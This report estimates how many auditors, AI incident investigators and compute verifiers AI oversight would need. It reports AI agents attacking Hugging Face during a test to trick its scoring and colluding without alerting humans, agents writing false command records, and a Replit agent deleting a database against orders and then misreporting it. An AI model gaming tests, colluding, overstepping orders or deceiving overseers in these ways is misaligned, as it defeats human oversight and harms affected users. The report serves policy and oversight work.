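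The research organisations Apollo Research and Transluce do similar work testing AI models. Governments employ evaluators too. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff, and the European Union's AI Office reported more than 125 staff in total. Much of the AI Office's work is on regulation, research funding and innovation policy, so its total is a poor guide to how many people there can test a model. A full count would also include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government.

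These figures can't be added together to give the number of AI auditors, because many of the people are researchers who have never led an audit, and one person's work may support several organisations. METR, for example, has a contract to help the AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI and is also a partner of the UK institute. Such bodies probably have a few hundred people at most who could lead difficult tests of a frontier model.

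The UK government's figure of about 12,500 people in AI assurance covers a much wider group, including consultants who help a bank or hospital use AI responsibly. Most people in that group have no reason to learn how to test a frontier model for biological weapons knowledge. If one in a hundred could do so, there would be about 125 of them, but nobody has measured the proportion.

The wider pool could fill many of the governance and security posts in an audit team. A consultant who reviews how banks manage risk could learn to review a frontier developer's procedures, and someone who tests the security of a bank's network could test a developer's. But these recruits would help little with model testing, which accounts for most of the estimated work.

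### Laws, pledges and pilots

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. If six developers each needed one audit a year, the number of auditors required would depend heavily on the effort per audit. At 230 person-weeks per audit, the lowest total in the experts' estimates, the work would take 31 full-time equivalents (FTE), assuming 44 productive weeks a year. If two people spent three weeks on each audit, it would take less than one FTE.

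Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only to satisfy a law. This can affect staffing, as when European employers quickly filled data protection officer posts by giving the title to people who already had other duties.

California adopted two laws on auditors in 2026. SB 813 sets standards for independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a register of evaluators. The register could eventually provide the first official count of the profession, though it would include only people who enrol. The governor also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the most powerful developers should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. Requiring embedded evaluators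 would probably create many more jobs than the register will.

Other governments have made less specific commitments. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so, but the Commission decides how often to use that power. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

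Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that includes independent assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its new agreements with outside assessors to the accord. These agreements and Anthropic's arrangement with METR are the best available evidence of how many people do assessment work as a result of such pledges.

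Anthropic gives METR's six employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report, and with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture.

OpenAI announced four agreements in November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside the company for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. An OpenAI post quoted by the blogger thezvi mentions plans for a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for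 successful actions. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

Each agreement covers only part of an audit. Thezvi points out that none of the assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports complaints that the assessors' access is too narrow.

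Earlier work at OpenAI used even fewer people. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. METR says they found several new weaknesses. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers investigated the attack on Hugging Face and spent six days on site.

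| Work at OpenAI | People | Time | Person-weeks |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Hugging Face inquiry | 3 | 6 days on site | 3.6 |
| Test of the monitoring system | 2 | 3 weeks | 6 |
| Apollo Research's pilot | 6 | 4 months | about 102 |

The figure for the Hugging Face inquiry covers only time on site, so the researchers probably spent more time on it in total. Apollo Research's pilot will still take roughly 17 times as much work as the test of the monitoring system. A handful of people can find important faults in one system within weeks, but following a model through training, testing and internal use takes far more work.

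### Estimates from other dangerous industries

Stein and colleagues estimated how many public staff AI audits might need by looking at regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants, which have employed auditors for decades. Their study compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all American. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves in industries where failures could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, claims were costly to check and the evidence was sensitive. They were also more involved where a few companies dominated the market.

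Stein and colleagues believe the most sensitive tests of AI models may fit this description. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in those tests, and that private firms carry out most governance audits, security audits and benchmarks under public supervision.

For each industry, they estimated how many of the regulator's staff worked on audits and divided that number by the industry's revenue. They then multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for the American generative AI industry in 2024.

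The aviation estimate shows how the method works. The US Federal Aviation Administration had 5,140 staff in the division that supervises flying and 1,354 in the one that certifies aircraft. Public documents did not show how many did auditing work, so Stein and colleagues divided each division's staff equally among its listed duties. This gave 1,370 auditing staff in the first division and 452 in the second, or 1,822 in all. They put American revenue from commercial aircraft at about $63 billion, or 28.9 auditing staff per billion dollars. At that ratio, an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue would need about 720, which they report as a range of 600 to 900.

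AI revenue has risen several-fold since 2024, so the last column of the table repeats the calculation for an industry of $100 billion.

| Auditing regime | Audit staff in the US | Scaled to $25 billion | Scaled to $100 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 5,000–8,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 2,400–3,600 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | under 30 | 250–400 | 1,000–1,600 |
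| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 400–800 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU could need hundreds of auditing staff. They call their estimates rough and warn that demand for audits does not necessarily match the size of the AI industry.

That warning matters more now that revenue has grown. With six frontier developers, the aviation ratio gives about 120 public auditors per developer at $25 billion in revenue and about 480 at $100 billion. Yet the extra revenue might come entirely from more customers using the same models. If competition then halved prices, the estimate would halve too, although the models would be just as dangerous. A developer that gave away a powerful model would add nothing to the estimate.

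The nuclear figure also uses a different kind of denominator. Stein and colleagues divided by aircraft sales for aviation, but by the industry's cybersecurity spending, about $0.36 billion, for nuclear cybersecurity. Sales of nuclear electricity are far larger and would have produced a much lower ratio. Applying the nuclear ratio to AI developers' total revenue therefore treats all of that revenue as if it were a security budget.

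The staff count is also doubtful. It includes 36 people at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but only 12 of them support the cybersecurity programme. Another 12 work on rules about whether plant workers are fit for duty, and 12 work on exercises in which mock attackers test a plant's guards. Dividing 36 by $0.36 billion gives 100 staff per billion dollars, not the 66.67 that Stein and colleagues report. At $25 billion, counting all 36 would give 2,500 AI auditors, while counting only the 12 cybersecurity staff would give about 830. The published range of 1,250 to 2,000 is therefore too unreliable to use as a target.

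Low ratios can also be misleading. Stein and colleagues count only two staff overseeing accounting audits at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, because private firms do the auditing. Their estimate excludes the many accountants at those firms. If private firms carried out most AI audits, there could likewise be many auditors but only a small public staff.

All these ratios are based on how many people regulators employed, which may be fewer than they needed. Stein and colleagues did not measure how well the audits worked. The comparison supports the claim that governments employ hundreds of people to audit some dangerous industries, but an AI regulator cannot use it to work out how many people to hire.

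### An estimate from Apollo Research's pilot

A better estimate starts with the number of developers, the number of assessments each one needs and the work each assessment takes. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, a recent example of this work, has six evaluators. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. They will check whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

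Six people working full time for four months (about 17 weeks) would provide 102 person-weeks. Their subject is only part of what an audit should cover. Brundage and colleagues list four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and wider social harm such as addiction to AI. If six developers each had one assessment of this size in every category each year, the 24 assessments would take 2,448 person-weeks, or about 56 FTE at 44 productive weeks per person.

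The example assumes that every assessment takes the same amount of work, that preparation and report writing fit within the four months, and that one assessment a year is enough. The next table changes some of these assumptions.

| Assumptions | FTE needed |
|---|---:|
| Original example | 56 |
| 40 productive weeks instead of 44 | 61 |
| A quarter more time for preparation and reports | 70 |
| Ten developers instead of six | 93 |
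| Two independent teams for every assessment | 111 |
| Ten developers, two teams and 40 productive weeks | 204 |
| Original example, with AI tools halving the work | 28 |

In 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter suggesting that several evaluation groups be given access to each developer. A second team might notice what the first missed, but it could also double the number of staff needed.

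How much time AI tools save evaluators is uncertain. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They wrote in their report, as quoted by Mother Jones, that the agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Evaluators who have to check an agent's work carefully may save little time.

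Complete teams would require more than 56 people, because each team can finish only two 17-week assessments in a year of 44 productive weeks. Six developers would need three teams for each of the four risk categories, or 12 teams of six people, for a total of 72. If every developer wanted all its assessments in the same four months, they would need 144 people at once.

An estimate of 56 FTE is more than twice METR's technical staff but well below the number the UK institute reported in 2025. There may therefore be enough people with relevant skills for audits of this depth, although most already have other work. The needs gap depends on how many could leave that work and whether they cover all four categories of risk.

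The estimate would be much larger if the experts whom Stein and colleagues consulted are right about the most demanding audits. They put the work at about 230 to 2,000 person-weeks for a single model. Four assessments on the scale of Apollo Research's pilot come to 408 person-weeks per developer, near the lower end of that range. If six developers each released one major model a year, the audits would require 31 to 270 FTE by the experts' figures. With four major releases each, they would require roughly 125 to 1,080 FTE, unless auditors could reuse much of their earlier work.

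### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison shows how small the METR team is. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. He said large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents while also trying to design their own tests.

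Krell gave an opinion without staffing figures, but the experts' estimates support his view of the size of the task. Six people with 44 productive weeks each provide 264 person-weeks a year, slightly more than the lowest estimate for a full audit of one model. Anthropic releases several models a year. The team could still do valuable work on a narrower set of risks, as the two people who tested OpenAI's monitoring system did.

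Bank examiners work for a public authority, and the law requires banks to show examiners their records, whereas METR's employees are at Anthropic by agreement. Examiners can also rely on settled accounting rules and many years of earlier examinations. AI evaluators often have to invent their own tests, so a team of the same size would probably get through less of the company's work.

Resident teams help with staffing because they give evaluators steady work between major releases, which nuclear forensics specialists lacked once weapons testing stopped. Developers also don't have to explain their systems to a new group every few months.

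Placing six resident evaluators at each of six developers would require 36 people. If every evaluator spent six months elsewhere after two years at a developer, to avoid becoming too close to its staff, the number would rise to 45. Teams of 20 with the same rotation would require 150. Even 45 is almost twice the number of technical staff METR now has.

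## Who can establish the cause of an AI incident

An incident investigation needs different specialists to find out which system acted, who is responsible and why the model behaved as it did.

### Finding the system that acted

Digital forensics specialists gather records of logins, network traffic and cloud services, put them in order and trace an intruder from one machine to the next. Police forces, security companies and large businesses already employ them, though they have new things to learn about AI. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argues in a talk abstract on the website of NIST (2026), the American standards institute, that every phase of incident response needs rethinking when the target is a model or an AI agent. Responders have to start by listing the models and training data an organisation holds.

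OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test and left plenty of conventional evidence. Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Even so, OpenAI took at least a week from the first misbehaviour to discover that its own models were responsible.

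Agents can also leave false evidence. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* describes a case from July 2025 in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite an order to change nothing. The agent then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data, and it fabricated records. The agent's account would have misled an investigator who relied on it, so records that the agent could not edit are much better evidence. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

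### Deciding who is responsible

If a person or a hostile state may have directed the system, intelligence analysts compare the tools, targets and timing with earlier attacks and look for other evidence, such as intercepted messages. They usually state how confident they are in their answer, because a capable attacker can imitate somebody else. Lawyers then decide whether anyone broke a legal duty.

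Responsibility for the Hugging Face attack is mainly a legal question, since the agents belonged to OpenAI and were running its test. Senator Josh Hawley has called reckless the company's decision to continue testing after it detected problematic behaviour, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. A forensics specialist could establish when a warning reached OpenAI's staff and who read it, but a court, a regulator or a legislature would have to judge whether continuing was reckless.

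### Explaining the model's behaviour

Conventional responders can often explain ordinary malware by reading its code, which contains the attacker's instructions. A language model has no such list of instructions, and its behaviour depends on its training, the task it received and everything it read during the task. The logs may show every command an agent ran without showing why it ran them.

Responders also want to stop the damage quickly, which can make the cause harder to find. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had carried out most of it and barred its own researchers from using it. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could run the model again to see what set off the behaviour.

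Reading transcripts is one of the three main ways machine learning specialists can look for the cause of an incident. Transcripts record what an agent read, what it did and often the reasoning it wrote before each step. According to the first reports, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The transcripts pointed mainly to a different purpose, which was to find information about how the test was scored so that the agents could trick the scoring program. Hiding the answers more securely would not have solved that problem. Written reasoning is still imperfect evidence, because a model may leave out something that influenced it.

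Experiments can test an explanation, but they need many repetitions when the behaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, an investigator who replays the task 100 times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. Raising the chance to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 runs. An incident with many agents is even harder to replay, since each agent may be responding to messages from hundreds of others.

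The remaining method is to study the training data. Investigators can search it for similar behaviour that training rewarded, or retrain a model without part of the data and see whether the behaviour disappears. This takes a lot of compute and people who know how developers train frontier models. It also requires access to the data, which the developer usually controls.

Few people seem to have all these skills, judging by a job advertisement from METR. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* role requires experience of investigating severe security incidents from start to finish and a good understanding of how developers train and deploy models. The advertisement lists experience with training data, the inner workings of models and experiments on them only as "nice to haves", along with a background in intelligence, law enforcement or accident investigation. Recruits would probably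 work with one to four colleagues, who could supply the skills they lack.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The inquiry team consisted of three AI researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

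OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days at its offices, but it invited them back twice because the evidence was incomplete. Their conclusions changed as they received more evidence.

| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | What the team learned about its evidence |
|---|---:|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then 285 | It could not tell how much was missing |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Most of the relevant activity was missing |
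| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | It now had the great majority, and some entries were false |

The team measured the gaps in the transcripts by picking messages at random and searching for the agents that wrote them. On the second visit, it could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. After the third visit, the team could trace 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and probably knew which agents had written another six. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, it would have used less than a third of the evidence.

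Besides the transcripts, the team received a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate, and it interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. It could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but took part because it might help other agents. The team found between three and six that briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

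The team also found that the test itself was a partial cause. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks had no legitimate solution, and agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. This helps explain how the episode began, but other models might have reported that the task was impossible instead.

The inquiry did not establish why these models responded by cheating. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they accepted requests from one another. The team could not investigate this because the agreed scope excluded the role of training. The scope also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were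 adequate.

The team also could not answer some questions within the scope. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the team does not know why. At least 96 transcripts contained false records of commands. The examples the team found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, could remove confidential material from the report, and limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 passages. The investigators said that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report. They also admitted that not wanting to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their editing decisions.

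Critics objected more to the terms of the investigation than to the investigators. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that the law may have to require investigations with full access and editorial independence. *METR DFIR Role*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, objects that a company under investigation can withdraw any access it grants. In a letter published on Capitol Releases, a senator asked OpenAI whether it had withheld information from the investigators. A larger team would not have widened the agreed scope, but with more time on the full data it could have checked more of the evidence itself.

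### 70,000 messages and 1,300 transcripts

Reading 70,000 messages at one minute each takes about 1,170 hours, or 29 forty-hour weeks. Three people sharing the work would need nearly ten weeks. One minute is optimistic, because the messages were full of abbreviations and about 6,000 of the items were files.

The transcripts were much longer. Wijk and colleagues say many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. If the average was only one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words, one transcript would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and 1,300 would take 65,000 hours. That would be a year's work for about 37 people, each working 40 hours a week for 44 weeks.

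The team therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving humans, and picked out passages for the researchers to inspect. The team says it could not have done a similar investigation in the time it had without the agents.

However, automated reading missed important things. An early search for deception overlooked the false records of commands, which the team discovered only on its third visit. A later search designed to find them missed at least one known case. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also wrote more than 1,000 pages of analysis, and the researchers did not have time to study the results of several searches.

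Human readers can estimate how often the software fails by checking a random sample of transcripts, but even a sample takes a long time. Suppose 13 of the 1,300 transcripts contain something serious that the software missed. A person who reads 100 at random has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 13. At 50 hours each, reading them would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years' work for one person.

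The choice of model for reading the transcripts also matters. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The team noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case played down a plainly deceptive act. They found no sign that the model had lied to them, but doubted they would have noticed if it had. Another developer's model could provide a useful second reading, if OpenAI allowed it to process confidential transcripts.

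Automated reading saves investigators a lot of work on routine searches, but they still need experience to decide what to search for, notice when a result looks wrong and understand enough of the surrounding events to correct it.

### METR's proposal for outside investigations

METR had published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. Under the proposal, developers would keep a record of incidents, and independent researchers would lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones.

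According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. METR also wants them to investigate the cause by finding out whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with it.

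The inquiry at OpenAI gave investigators only part of the access METR proposed.

| METR's proposal | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Read complete transcripts | Nearly complete by the third visit |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| For the deepest inquiries, retrain without some of the data | Outside the agreed scope |
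| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, four weeks from agreement to publication |

METR accepts that a narrower first inquiry can give the public basic facts sooner. At OpenAI, however, the team lacked the access needed to explain the agents' behaviour. It could describe in detail what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but had few means of finding out how they came to behave that way.

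Three researchers with AI tools could read transcripts and interview people, but a full investigation would also involve searching the training data and retraining models. For that, they would need engineers experienced in large training runs, either on their own team or on loan from the developer.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

People who want a public investigator for AI often point to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents. In *Fortune*'s account, *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of a crash investigation as OpenAI did.

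The NTSB took about a year to investigate the collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people. It made 50 recommendations, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'* (2026). *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the NTSB blamed the Federal Aviation Administration, the government's own aviation regulator, for letting helicopters fly too close to the airport and failing to act on the data. An investigator working inside the regulator would have found it harder to blame the agency.

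The NTSB has only about 400 employees to investigate accidents in the air, on railways and roads, at sea and in pipelines. It investigates more than a thousand aviation accidents a year, most of them involving small aircraft. It manages with so few people partly because the companies involved supply their own experts.

Under the party system, the NTSB invites the airline, the manufacturers and sometimes the trade unions to join an investigation. Their engineers work in groups under NTSB investigators and help establish the facts. The companies can suggest conclusions, but NTSB staff analyse the evidence and the board decides the probable cause. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a company in the investigation. The NTSB does not decide who should pay damages, and American law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages.

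An engineer who designed part of an aircraft may understand it better than anyone in government, but her employer could lose a great deal of money if that part caused a crash. *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND Corporation study that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) commissioned in the late 1990s, found that the agency's investigators had heavy workloads and too little training. It also found that relying on experts from the companies involved created a potential conflict of interest, particularly after complex accidents. The study recommended that the NTSB make more use of independent specialists from universities and government laboratories.

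An overworked investigator has less time to test a manufacturer's explanation and more reason to accept it. A small team investigating AI incidents would face the same risk, since few people outside a frontier developer understand how it trained a particular model.

OpenAI's researchers helped the Hugging Face inquiry much as manufacturers' engineers help the NTSB. They explained the data, repeated some of the analysis by METR's team and found transcripts the team had missed. But the NTSB sets the scope of its own investigations, can demand evidence and publishes its conclusions without a company's permission. METR's team had none of these powers. A public body could give a small team those powers and still rely on developers' staff for technical help.

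### Proposals for a public investigator

The US government has tried something similar for cyberattacks. President Biden's 2021 order on cybersecurity called for safety review boards modelled on the NTSB, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. The resulting Cyber Safety Review Board consisted of officials and private security experts who kept their other jobs. It could not compel companies to hand over evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. A part-time board can review an investigation, but it can't replace staff who spend months collecting and reading evidence.

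Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body that investigates serious AI incidents full time. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they argue that no existing agency has both the authority and the expertise to examine the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. The body could demand documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To limit the burden on developers, it would investigate only incidents that met clear conditions, and the law would protect some confidential information.

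Senator Edward Markey's bill, introduced in September 2026, would create a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* says the board could issue subpoenas, would have to publish its findings and would also examine near misses. It would mainly investigate major cybersecurity incidents, so an AI agent that broke into a company would probably fall within its remit, but a model that gave dangerous medical advice might not. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a review board proposal with support from both parties.

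Other proposals would do less to create an investigative staff. In July 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* called for a thorough investigation of that one attack with help from independent auditors. Congressman Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous incidents to the Department of Commerce within seven days, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The department would learn about more incidents, but it would still need people who could check whether developers had explained them correctly.

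### How many investigators a public body would need

No public count exists of people qualified to investigate why an AI model caused harm, and no licence or job title identifies them. Counts of digital forensics specialists or machine-learning researchers would be poor substitutes, because thousands of the specialists have never studied a model's training and many of the researchers have never preserved evidence. The published accounts of the proposed bodies also contain no figures for how many investigators they would employ. The five members of Markey's proposed board would direct the work but would need staff to do it.

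The number of incidents is almost as uncertain. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 cases at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. That is not an annual total, and many of the cases may need only a short review, but it gives a rough idea of how quickly the work could grow. The table assumes 44 productive weeks a year and teams within the range METR expects for its own investigations.

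| Investigations a year | Team and duration | Full-time equivalents |
|---:|---|---:|
| 10 | 3 people for 4 weeks | 3 |
| 10 | 5 people for 13 weeks | 15 |
| 44 | 3 people for 4 weeks | 12 |
| 44 | 5 people for 13 weeks | 65 |

A body that investigated only the ten worst incidents a year could therefore manage with about 15 investigators, plus managers, lawyers and technical support. But four serious incidents in the same month would require four teams of five, or 20 people at once, and the few who could study training data might have to divide their time among all four incidents.

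Staff could still do useful work between incidents. METR expects its investigators to practise, build tools and test developers' monitoring systems, and a public body's staff could do the same.

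## The specialists needed to verify training compute

Auditors and incident investigators work mostly with a developer's records and models. Compute verifiers also work with chips, cables and electricity, and in the hardest case they work inside the data centres of a rival state that may be trying to deceive them. The number of verifiers needed depends heavily on how much of the checking machines can do.

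### Counting, locating and accounting for chips

Verifiers can start counting AI chips at the factory, because very few companies can make advanced ones. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of those chips. Supply-chain accountants could follow each batch from the factory to its buyer. Semiconductor engineers would judge whether a plant's declared output fits its equipment, and intelligence analysts would look for secret factories and hidden data centres.

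Inspectors can confirm where the chips are by comparing the serial numbers of those in a building with the delivery records. Armed forces may refuse these inspections because revealing the location of their chips could help an attacker.

Accounting for the work the chips did is harder. If the operator of the 10,000-chip data centre described earlier can explain only 7 million of its 7.2 million chip-hours for June, the other 200,000 could run about 280 chips all month. Engineers then have to find out whether chips were idle, broken or doing secret work during those hours.

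Experts differ on how much detail verifiers need. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says verifiers could check, now or soon, how compute is divided between training and inference (running a finished model). Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, doubts that such totals would catch a determined cheat. His design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) records evidence of every piece of work the chips do. He wants verifiers to be able to catch even a permitted model doing forbidden work. Verification teams would then need people who can judge what a model was used for, as well as people who can measure compute.

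### Who would build and run each layer

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could ideally expose a violation on its own. The three technical layers are security functions on the chip, network taps, and sensors that measure things such as electricity use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Inspectors would support the technical layers by checking that the equipment is genuine and properly installed.

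The table shows the main specialists for the layers that would operate inside a data centre.

| Layer | Design | Installation | Operation | Judging the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions on the chip | Chip designers, cryptographers | Chip manufacturers | Data-centre software engineers | Hardware-security specialists |
| Network taps | Circuit and network engineers, cryptographers | Technicians, watched by both sides | Network and storage engineers | Machine-learning engineers |
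| Power sensors | Electrical engineers | Electricians | Sensor technicians | Engineers who model the power use of AI work |
| Inspections and interviews | Lawyers, arms-control specialists | Site security staff | Inspectors, interviewers, interpreters | Intelligence analysts, AI specialists |

A chip could keep a record of the programs it ran and sign the record with a secret key. Some chips, such as Nvidia's H100, already have part of this ability. The H100 supports confidential computing, which lets an outsider confirm what code is running without seeing the data. But the outsider has to trust the chip, and Harack and colleagues say nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya describes researchers who hid a malicious function by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, which would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope.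 He adds that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Verification that relied on new chip functions would need very skilled hardware-security specialists, and probably help from designers at Nvidia and Huawei.

Network taps avoid some of this difficulty because engineers can add them to existing data centres and keep them simple. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The process has four steps:

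1. The tap copies the traffic and converts it into hashes, short codes that no longer match if anyone changes the data. The verifier receives only the hashes.
2. The operator stores the original data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure group of computers.
4. Those computers rerun the work and report whether it matches the operator's account and complies with the rules.

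Circuit engineers would build the taps, and the operator's storage engineers would keep the data. Machine-learning engineers would have to make the rerun match the original exactly. To do that, they would need to know the chip type, the exact model, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed at once, because small differences in rounding can change a model's output.

The secure computers also need staff. Cankaya recommends at least three separate groups of these computers at each site, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three groups might fit into three server racks, but they must come from different suppliers and share little code, or one flaw could affect them all. Three engineering teams would therefore have to do much of the same work separately.

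Power sensors can show how hard a chip was working, but not which model it ran. Engineers would compare the electricity a data centre used with the amount its declared work should have needed. Baker and colleagues list this power modelling among the problems researchers still have to solve. They also want tests to detect code and data that an operator has designed to make a false account look convincing.

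Verification would also require workers to manufacture the equipment. Power lines can carry hidden signals out of a building, and the filters that best prevent this are specialist products, assembled and tested mostly by hand. Cankaya wants electrical engineers to design a cheaper filter that factories could mass-produce.

### Inspectors, interviewers and assessors

Harack and colleagues think inspectors could realistically check a data centre's hardware when it joins the scheme, re-examine parts of it after maintenance or a complaint, and make random visits. They could not inspect every chip frequently, because the world already has millions of them.

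Random checks save a lot of work. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and an inspector needs ten minutes to examine one. Examining them all would take one person about ten years. If somebody has tampered with a share p of the chips, the chance of finding at least one of them in n random checks is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1,000 chips have been altered (p = 0.01), an inspector who makes 300 checks, which take 50 hours, has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 100 have been altered, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks, or 500 hours, for the same chance. The formula assumes that the inspector always recognises an altered chip. If recognising one requires a laboratory and a hardware-security specialist, 300 checks could take far longer than 50 hours.

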